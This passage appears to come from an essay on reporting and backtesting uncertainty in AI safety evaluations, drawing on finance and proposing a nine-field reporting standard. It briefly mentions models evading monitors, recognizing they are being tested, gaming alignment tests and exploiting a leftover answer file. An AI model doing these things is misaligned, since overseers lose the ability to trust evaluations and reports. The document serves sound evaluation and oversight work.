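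Financial planners complain instead that simulated ranges are too wide to use. In InvestmentNews' *Monte Carlo forecasts prove anything is possible — or not* (2022), the adviser Marcio Silveira described a 30-year-old who saves 30 percent of a $200,000 income. A simulation might show this client with $40 million at age 90, and Silveira avoids such forecasts for young clients because they look silly. He blames the assumption that each year's return is independent of the last, and the arithmetic supports him. If yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of about 16 percent, a sum invested for 60 years has a standard deviation of 0.16 × √60 = 1.24 on a logarithmic scale, so its 95th percentile is nearly eight times its median. The spread would be narrower if good decades tended to follow bad ones.

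Another adviser, Rick Ferri, sees no point in telling clients that they have a 5 percent chance of destitution, but that figure seems useful to a client who could still save more. In finance every input is an assumption, and Ferri makes a better point when he doubts that anyone has gone back to check whether the simulated projections were accurate. Alec Quaid, a planner who uses simulations, values them for showing clients where a plan fails, which doesn't require the percentages to be exact.

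PetroWiki's *Challenges with probabilistic models*, a reference page for oil engineers, reports that companies often have a few simulation experts whose distributions are reduced to a mean or a median before anyone else sees them.

### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

From 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands show the range of likely outcomes around the central forecast. In November 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5 percent. It reached 11.1 percent in October 2022.

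The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), he advised it to replace the fan charts with alternative scenarios, which show what would happen to inflation, and how policy might respond, if a particular assumption failed. He argued that the charts had weak conceptual foundations and conveyed little that the Bank could not communicate more directly, and that the public paid them little attention. The Bank committed to acting on all the recommendations and gave scenarios a larger role in its reports. In May 2025, for example, it described one in which demand was weaker than expected and another in which inflation was more persistent.

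The case for scenarios is strong where nobody can justify the width of a band. This argument is close to the objection that risk claims are falsely precise. But a scenario without a probability can't fail a backtest. The Bank's critics could point to 2022 because the fan charts had stated probabilities that could be checked against the outcome.

### What could play the part of market outcomes for AI

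A bank can check its stated range against the day's result each evening. AI developers have no daily result, but four kinds of later evidence could partly test their ranges.

One check is for an outside evaluator to repeat the test. This is the cheapest check, but the result needs careful interpretation because the repeat has sampling error too. The model that answered 140 of 200 questions correctly had an interval of 63.6 to 76.4 percent. If the evaluator uses 200 new questions of the same kind, the new score will fall inside that interval only about 83 percent of the time, even if nobody has made a mistake. To predict the score on a second test of the same size, the developer has to widen the margin by a factor of √2, from 6.4 to 9.0 points, which gives 61 to 79 percent. An evaluator who overlooks this will wrongly accuse some honest developers of overconfidence.

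Retesting the same model later with stronger elicitation checks a different claim. The model that completed 20 of 50 hacking tasks had an interval reaching 53.8 percent. If somebody with better software gets 35 of 50 (70 percent) from it a year later, the interval was still a fair description of the first setup but a poor guide to what the model could do. The developer could have stated a separate range for the best score anyone would achieve within a year. Checking that range requires the developer to keep old models available for testing.

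Developers can also use their data to forecast the next model's results before testing it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's account that Anthropic's internal records included forecasts of a future model's metrics. Outsiders can score such forecasts only if the company publishes them, or deposits them with an evaluator, before the results come in.

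Observed misuse and incidents are the evidence closest to what a risk claim is about, but they are also the hardest to count. A developer sees only the misuse it detects, so a fall in the recorded rate can mean fewer attackers or worse detection. Incidents have nonetheless changed published ratings, including Anthropic's rating for misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on that report, says the company also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months. The gap was enough to show that the earlier rating had rested on a mistake, whether or not an attack had occurred.

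### Scoring a developer's past ranges

Suppose a developer has published twenty 90 percent ranges, four for each of five releases, and the later results fall inside 14 of them. A well-calibrated developer would expect two misses, and this one has six. The chance of six or more is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5, which is about 1.1 percent.

The developer was probably overconfident. We can also use the Basel zones. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank's rulebook, tells banks with non-standard sample sizes to calculate the boundaries from binomial probabilities. Under the rule in *Backtesting exception KPI*, amber starts at the count where the chance of that many breaches or fewer reaches 95 percent, and red starts where it reaches 99.99 percent. For twenty 90 percent ranges, amber starts at four misses and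 red at eight, so six is amber.

The test is weak, as it was for banks. A developer whose ranges miss 20 percent of the time, twice the stated rate, would stay in the green zone 41 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If a new model is better than expected at everything, all four of its ranges may miss together, and the twenty ranges then give little more information than five. The evaluator should also check whether the misses fall above or below the range. Six results above the range mean the developer keeps underestimating its models, which is much more worrying in a dangerous-capability evaluation than six below.

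A developer could pass any count of misses by giving ranges of 0 to 100 percent. The interval score, a standard measure among statisticians, prevents this by charging for width. For a 90 percent range,

score = width + 20 × distance of the result outside the range,

and lower is better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10 percent that the range leaves out. With this penalty, forecasters get the best average score by stating the range they actually believe. Here are five invented forecasts for a new model:

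| Test | Stated range | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | 30 to 50% | 58% | 20 + 20 × 8 = 180 |
| Virology questions | 45 to 65% | 61% | 20 |
| Software repairs | 60 to 80% | 83% | 20 + 20 × 3 = 80 |
| AI research tasks | 20 to 40% | 37% | 20 |
| Evading a monitor | 10 to 30% | 22% | 20 |

The average score is 64. If the developer had extended each range by ten points at both ends, every result would have fallen inside and the average would have improved to 40. Ranges of 0 to 100 percent would have scored 100, which is worse than the developer's actual score. The developer should therefore have given wider ranges, but not so wide that they ruled nothing out.

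### Checking Anthropic's claim about its own speed

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a missing range can matter. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2," which is where its safety policy sets a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

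METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of how it differs from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

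If an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.2 in either direction, there is a 44 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Even after some allowance for Anthropic's belief that its estimate ran high, that chance is far too large to rule out crossing the threshold. Anthropic did acknowledge some doubt in the public report, where, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, it wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. But readers couldn't tell from those words that the odds could be close to even. A published range of, say, 1.5 to 2.5 would have made that obvious.

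In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a fuller estimate. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included; according to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7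 to 1.9.

This leaves the question open under the rule for comparing a range with a threshold, although Cotra reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic first wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of November 10, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models.

This check was weaker than a backtest. METR relied largely on Anthropic's own figures, so it checked how the company had reported its evidence more than whether the evidence was right. The August report and the October estimate were also separated by two months of fast progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Still, the check found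 that a public claim sounded more certain than the private one, in the direction that suited the company, which no outsider could have found from the public text.

The episode also provides a rough check on some earlier forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That range is below METR's interval, and its top end equals the lowest figure that would not have surprised METR. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. This fits the later estimate, but because the claim had no upper limit, no estimate above 1.5 could have contradicted it.

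Anthropic's conversion from staff productivity to overall progress fared worse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's earlier claim that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it then observed, which taken literally means a gain of about 40 times. Redwood guessed that speeding up researchers' work by about five times would be enough, and thought that another group's model implied about eight. By October, Anthropic staff were reporting an average gain of about 12 times, while METR put overall progress at about double. The staff figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Even so, 12 is closer to both five and eight than to 40. Because Anthropic didn't publish a range for its conversion, we can't tell whether the result fell outside the range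 it thought plausible or was only far from its central estimate.

### Catastrophes and short records

None of this tests the most important claim, which is how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a developer puts the chance at 0.1 percent a year and a critic puts it at 1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99.0 percent under the developer's estimate and 90.4 percent under the critic's, so the evidence would favour the developer's estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe, and the annual chance would have to stay constant throughout, which nobody expects.

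The banks' experience suggests that a good record on ordinary days wouldn't show that stated ranges can be trusted either. The banks' limits looked too cautious until 2007. Similarly, an AI developer might predict benchmark scores very well for years and then be badly wrong about the first model that can hide what it is doing.

Records are also short. In its February risk report, Anthropic expected to publish a new one every three to six months. At four types of risk per report, as in August, that makes 8 to 16 ratings a year, compared with a bank's 250 daily results. Models change even faster than the reports. METR published its summary for Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and the one for Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. A developer on that schedule, stating four ranges per release, would need about a year to produce twenty ranges, and by then few people would still be using the model that the first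 ones described.

I think a developer can build a useful track record for its stated ranges even though its models are replaced often. A bank's trading positions change every day, but the Basel backtest still works because it judges the bank's method of setting limits. A developer's forecasting team and methods can likewise be judged across many models. The record loses value when the method changes or when new models differ in kind from the ones the team learned on, and both happen often in AI.

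A single outcome can also make a poor argument look better than it was. Later evidence supported Anthropic's February rating for automated research, which METR (2026) had found poorly supported at the time. Scoring only the conclusion would have given Anthropic full credit.

The steps that lead to a catastrophe can still be tested. If a developer claims its monitoring would catch 85 to 95 percent of a model's attempts at sabotage, outsiders can plant 200 harmless imitations. If the monitor catches 150, or 75 percent (Wilson interval 68.6 to 80.5 percent), the test has shown that the stated range was wrong without harming anyone. Outsiders can test how often safeguards fail in the same way, and developers can forecast how many accounts they will ban for attempted misuse next quarter. People who supply the other inputs can practise on questions that will be answered within months, and analysts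 can widen those people's ranges according to how often they miss.

Planted attempts resemble the ones testers have thought of, so they are likely to be easier to catch than those of a capable model trying to avoid detection. If a monitor misses planted attempts, that is strong evidence against a safety claim, but catching them is much weaker evidence for the claim.

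## A reporting standard that shows the uncertainty

Outsiders can check a stated range later only if the developer wrote down what it covers and how they calculated it. Nine entries are enough for most evaluations. The first eight apply to any test of a model, and the ninth only to risk claims.

| Field | What the developer states | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target quantity | What the score should estimate, and for what kind of user | Whether the result says anything about other questions |
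| 2. Items, groups and runs | The number of tasks, of independent groups and of attempts at each task | How much independent evidence there is |
| 3. Estimate and interval | The count, the score, the interval, its confidence level and its method | Sampling error |
| 4. Varied conditions | The score after each important test condition changes | How far the result depends on the testers' choices |
| 5. Grader accuracy | How often the grader wrongly passes an answer, and how often it wrongly fails one | Marking errors |
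| 6. Known biases | Each suspected bias, its likely direction, and its size if anybody knows it | Errors that more testing would not reduce |
| 7. Threshold and rule | The threshold, how the interval decides the outcome, and the date of the rule | Whether the developer chose the rule after seeing the result |
| 8. Overturning result | The result that would have changed the conclusion | How close the decision was |
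| 9. Risk inputs | The range and basis of each input, how the inputs move together, and which matters most | The assumptions behind the claim |

The other entries depend on the target quantity. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the testers measured and what claims that supports. In one of Batalis's examples, from biology, researchers measure less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells might have made just as much of the protein and broken it down faster.

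AI safety tests can have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. A plain pass rate covers only the tendency, so a developer that adopts this definition has to report severity as well.

The number of runs matters most for agents. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a substantial gap, for every model tested, between solving a task once and solving it every time. Field 4 should include the hardware as well as the prompts, because the computing set-up alone can shift a coding agent's score by more than the few points that often separate the leading models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

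For field 6, the direction of a possible error is useful even when nobody knows its size. One limitation listed in Anthropic's August risk report is "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe," so readers know which way the estimate might be wrong.

### What existing standards ask for

The closest existing standard is STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used to compare three developers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller version.

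| Field | What STREAM asks for | What a developer could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Items, groups and runs | The number of items and, for full credit, of runs | The number of independent groups |
| Interval | "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty", with the level of any confidence interval | Whether it covers other questions or only these |
| Varied conditions | Results under "major, safety-relevant variations", or a statement that nobody tested any | Any variation at all, if it explains why |
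| Grader accuracy | Whether anyone checked an automatic grader and, for full credit, how well the grades agreed | Separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers |
| Threshold | For full credit, the scores that would show a capability to be present or absent, and whether the developer set them beforehand | How the interval affects the decision |
| Overturning result | "what evidence could have 'falsified' the conclusion(s)" and, for full credit, whether the developer registered it in advance | – |

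STREAM's own model answer shows the gap in the interval row. It gives a mean score of 47.3 percent over ten runs, with a 95 percent interval of 42.1 to 52.5 percent. Another model answer gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the variation between runs, the margin for ten runs is 1.96 × 8.2/√10 = 5.1 points, almost exactly the 5.2 points reported. The interval therefore seems to describe repeated runs of the same questions. It would satisfy STREAM, but a reader might well think it applies to virology questions in general.

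Agreement between graders also leaves the rate of unsafe answers uncertain. Suppose an automatic grader flags 80 of 1,000 answers as unsafe and agrees with human experts on 94.4 percent of them, which leaves 56 disagreements. The true number of unsafe answers could be as low as 24, if the grader wrongly flagged all 56, or as high as 136, if it missed all 56. Because the same agreement figure is consistent with true rates from 2.4 to 13.6 percent, field 5 requires the two kinds of error to be reported separately.

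STREAM is strongest on falsification. In its model answer, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that beginners' success rises by at least 30 percentage points with the model's help. But if a trial finds a rise of 25 points with an interval of 10 to 40, the developer could report that the condition was not met, although the trial had not ruled out a rise of 30. A complete rule specifies whether the estimate or the whole interval has to reach 30 points.

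NIST's guidance is voluntary and covers less ground. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. It has sections on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It deals only with automated benchmarks, so it doesn't extend to trials with people or to risk claims. In November the agency sought comments on a further draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

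Government AI institutes in several countries work together through a network that also publishes advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is, like NIST AI 800-2, about automated tests. A broader post from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals" and is clearer than STREAM about what they should cover. It describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 percent, which is what the Wilson method gives. (The basic formula gives 76 to 90.)

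ISED also asks evaluators to report how extensively people checked an automatic grader and to disclose their relationship with the developer. That relationship belongs in field 7, next to the name of whoever holds the rule.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, but the code also accepts a word such as "moderate". Other parts of the code come closer to fields 6 and 8. Signatories leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that weak elicitation made a model look less capable. They also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for releasing the model. The full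 reports go to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

In its November 2026 advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests, Anthropic concedes that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." That is a good argument for including fields 1, 5 and 6, which an interval can't replace.

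American state law requires less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, to publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results. The law doesn't require a range or a margin of error, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published "less than two" while privately thinking the odds of that were close to even might conceivably violate that rule, but the rule doesn't require it to publish the odds.

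New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these duties requires developers to state uncertainty. A developer could still promise in its own framework to report ranges, and an auditor could then check whether it did.

### What finance requires

Companies listed in the United States have had to publish figures on their market risk since the late 1990s. Item 305 of the securities regulator's Regulation S-K gives them three options:

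- a table of the affected contracts, with their values and expected cash flows by year;
- a sensitivity analysis, showing the loss if interest rates, exchange rates or prices changed by a stated amount;
- value at risk for a stated period and probability.

An AI standard shouldn't copy the options, because they make companies hard to compare, but two of the details are more useful. A company that chooses sensitivity analysis normally has to assume a change of at least 10 percent, which prevents it from appearing safe by testing only a tiny change. A company that materially changes its method has to explain why and give comparable figures for the previous year. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to run last year's model on this year's test.

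International accounting standards require sensitivity figures in several places. The most useful example for AI is the rule on goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Suppose a company lists a business in its books at $100 million and estimates that it is worth $120 million, assuming sales grow 3 percent a year. If growth of 2 percent would wipe out the $20 million difference, and 2 percent is reasonably possible, the company must disclose all of these figures. Readers can then see how far off the growth assumption would have to be to eliminate the difference. Field 8 applies the same idea to test results, and it works almost unchanged for risk claims.

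EU banks face a stricter rule for assets that are hard to price. They have to estimate a price at which they are 90 percent confident they could sell. If a bank's accounts value a bond at €100 million but the bank is 90 percent confident of getting at least €96 million, it deducts the €4 million difference from its capital, subject to some allowance for diversification. The bank can still publish its best estimate, but regulators use the cautious one to judge its safety.

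An AI developer could do this too. The model that completed 20 of 50 hacking tasks scored 40 percent, and by the Wilson method we can be 90 percent confident that its true success rate is below about 49 percent. A regulator could then use 49 percent as the model's rate. Because the law fixes the confidence level, nobody can pick a convenient one afterwards. The level needs more thought, though, because 90 percent confidence is less suitable for biological weapons risk than for bonds.

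### One evaluation, reported twice

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into computer networks. The system card might report the result in one sentence: "The model solved 34 percent of our intrusion tasks, below our threshold of 50 percent." A reader would reasonably conclude that the developer had ruled out the capability.

Here is the same evaluation with the first eight fields filled in.

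| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Target quantity | The share of intrusion tasks like these that a skilled criminal could complete with the model, spending up to $500 a task, without access to its weights |
| 2. Items, groups and runs | 120 tasks in 40 simulated networks; two attempts at each task, costing $100 each |
| 3. Estimate and interval | 82 successes in 240 attempts (34%); 95% interval 25 to 45%, Wilson method, adjusted for tasks that share a network |
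| 4. Varied conditions | On one task from each network, the model solved 14 of 40 at the first attempt, 16 with different agent software, 17 with four times the budget, 21 when allowed five attempts, and 8 against AI defenders |
| 5. Grader accuracy | People read all 85 apparent successes and rejected 3 in which the agent had found a leftover answer file. They also read 50 failures, and in 2 of them the test machine had crashed |
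| 6. Known biases | Probably too low, because nobody fine-tuned the model and it mentioned a possible test in 30% of attempts. Probably too high for well-defended networks |
| 7. Threshold and rule | Threshold 50%. The developer rules the capability out only if the whole interval lies below it. If any condition within the criminal's means scores above 45% in the small check, the full test follows in that condition. An outside evaluator received this rule on March 2, before testing |
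| 8. Overturning result | In a full test with five attempts at each task, 44 or fewer of the 120 tasks solved would rule the capability out, and 76 or more would rule it in |

The main interval lies below 50 percent, but a criminal with $500 can afford five attempts, and the model solved 21 of 40 tasks, or about 52 percent, when given five. Under the developer's own rule, the result is now inconclusive, and the safeguards stay on until the full test is done.

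The developer can work out the interval in three steps:

1. It calculates the success rate in each of the 40 networks. Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of 32 points. The standard error is then 32/√40 = 5.1 points.
2. It converts this into an equivalent number of independent attempts, 0.342 × 0.658/0.0506² ≈ 88.
3. It uses 88 in the Wilson formula, which gives 25 to 45 percent.

If the developer had treated all 240 attempts as independent, the interval would have been 28 to 40 percent. The figures of 44 and 76 in field 8 assume a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same network, which makes 120 tasks equivalent to about 60 independent ones.

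Field 9 applies if the developer also claims that the model will cause "0.2 serious intrusions a year." That figure is the product of three inputs.

| Input | Best guess | 90% range | Basis | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year by capable criminals | 40 | 10 to 160 | Judgement | 38% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 5% | 2.5 to 10% | 30 failures in 600 test requests, with the range widened for determined attackers | 10% |
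| Chance that the model's help then causes an intrusion that would not otherwise have happened | 10% | 2 to 50% | Judgement, informed by the intrusion test | 52% |

If the inputs are lognormal and independent, the median is 0.2 intrusions a year, the mean is 0.5 and the 90 percent range is 0.02 to 1.9. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to between 0.01 and 4.2. The last input matters most. If the developer is willing to accept at most one intrusion a year, the goodwill rule would also require it to report that the best guess reaches that limit when the last input rises from 10 to 50 percent, the top of that input's range.

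### Choosing how to show it

A developer also has to decide how to show uncertainty on a chart. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that when AI companies draw error bars at all, the bars usually extend one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68 percent of the time, but people tend to assume that it almost certainly does.

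The distinction matters most when readers compare two models. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error and their error bars just touch. If each bar extends k standard errors on either side of its score, the scores are 2k standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, so the gap equals k√2 standard errors of the difference.

- With bars of one standard error, k√2 = 1.41. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16 percent of the time if the models were equal.
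- With 95 percent intervals, k√2 = 2.77, and it would occur about 0.6 percent of the time.

Readers who look for a gap between the bars will therefore see too many differences on the first kind of chart and miss some real ones on the second. The second kind is usually the safer default for a release decision, but not when a developer wants to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, because overlapping bars would make a real increase look like no change. Reporting the paired difference with its own interval avoids both mistakes.

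Error bars also need labels. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic chart whose error bars come from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but are not identified as standard errors or intervals. The phrase also suggests that the bars leave out uncertainty from the choice of problems, which would make them too narrow for a claim about other problems.

Even a well-labelled interval has a hard edge, and readers tend to treat values just inside it as possible and values just outside it as impossible. On a bar chart, they also tend to judge values inside the coloured bar as more likely than values above it. Arawjo describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, where the colour fades towards the less likely values. Violin plots, which are wider where a value is more likely, worked equally well. For AI tests, Arawjo proposes a gradient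 plot that is solid across the 95 percent interval and fades through the 99 and 99.9 percent intervals. The experiments did not test this version, but drawing it requires no new data.

For an ordinary test score, a full distribution adds little to the count and the interval. It is more useful for a lopsided risk estimate like the one above, where the mean is more than twice the median. A developer can also state the important part in words, such as "about a one in eight chance of more than one serious intrusion a year."

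### Objections

Repeated agent runs are expensive. In the invented example, the 240 main attempts cost $24,000. The checks in field 4 cost another $36,000, including $16,000 for the fourfold budget and $12,000 for the extra attempts. The developer could have saved some of this by first checking whether success in the existing runs had levelled off. Settling the open question would take another 240 attempts and cost $24,000.

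Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate that choosing test items to suit each model can cut the cost of several safety benchmarks by 97 to 99 percent. But the method relies on results from many earlier models, which a new agent test won't have. A more general way to save money is to spend it only where a decision depends on the result. The other seven fields mostly take staff time, and ISED accepts that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk.

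Only a few entries in the standard risk revealing hazardous detail. An interval of 25 to 45 percent is no more useful to a criminal than a score of 34 percent. The danger lies in test questions, prompts and ways around the safeguards. Field 4 needs some care because naming the software that raised a score tells attackers what to use. A developer can publish the size of the change and withhold the name.

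McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details without penalty if an independent body sees those details and provides a statement for the report. ISED similarly distinguishes what evaluators tell the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. It also recommends keeping a large part of each test private, because future models may otherwise train on the questions.

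This depends on outsiders having real access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it does not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An independent evaluator should ask which of these reasons applies to each omission, because only the first concerns public safety.

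Readers may also get lost in the numbers. Few people will want all nine fields, and a minister deciding whether to intervene probably needs only one sentence: "We have not ruled out that the model can do this." That sentence should come first, with the table below it for anyone who wants to check. "34 percent, below our threshold" is just as short, but the minister would have wrongly concluded that the capability had been ruled out.

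The most serious objection is that a company can fill in every field and still mislead. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can meet their standard even if the tests behind it are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. A developer could vary only harmless conditions, or run five tests and report one. No table entry would by itself reveal whether training has simply taught the models to do well on companies' alignment tests, which Cotra says outsiders can hardly tell.

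Some measures would make this harder. An outside evaluator could choose one of the conditions in field 4 and write some of the tasks. The developer could deposit a list of every planned test and the decision rule, so that readers could notice missing results. It could also announce each outside review in advance. Otherwise, a company with a veto could block a review that nobody knew about, and the public would see only the reviews it allowed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though METR expects different terms in future.

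The August risk report also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment," in which Anthropic presents its own model's assessment. Such a review may well catch errors, but it isn't independent.

A false entry in a specific field is still easier to expose than a vague reassurance. If the developer in the example had written "five attempts: 15 of 40," another evaluator could repeat the check for about $20,000.

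### A minimum version

A small developer, or one reporting a minor test, can fit the essentials into five sentences. They state the count and interval, the condition that raised the score most, the likely direction of any bias, the threshold with its date, and the conclusion with the result that would change it. For the invented evaluation they would read:

"The model succeeded in 82 of 240 attempts (34 percent; 95 percent interval 25 to 45) at 120 intrusion tasks in 40 simulated networks. In a sample of 40 tasks, it solved 14 with one attempt at each and 21 with five. Its true capability may be higher, because we did not fine-tune it and it sometimes showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. We set a threshold of 50 percent on March 2, before testing. We have not ruled out that the model reaches this threshold. We would rule it out only if the model solved 44 or fewer of the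 120 tasks with five attempts at each."

A risk claim needs one more sentence that gives its 90 percent range and the input that affects it most, for example: "We expect 0.5 serious intrusions a year on average (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.9, if the inputs are independent), and this figure depends mainly on our judgement of how often the model's help would make the difference."
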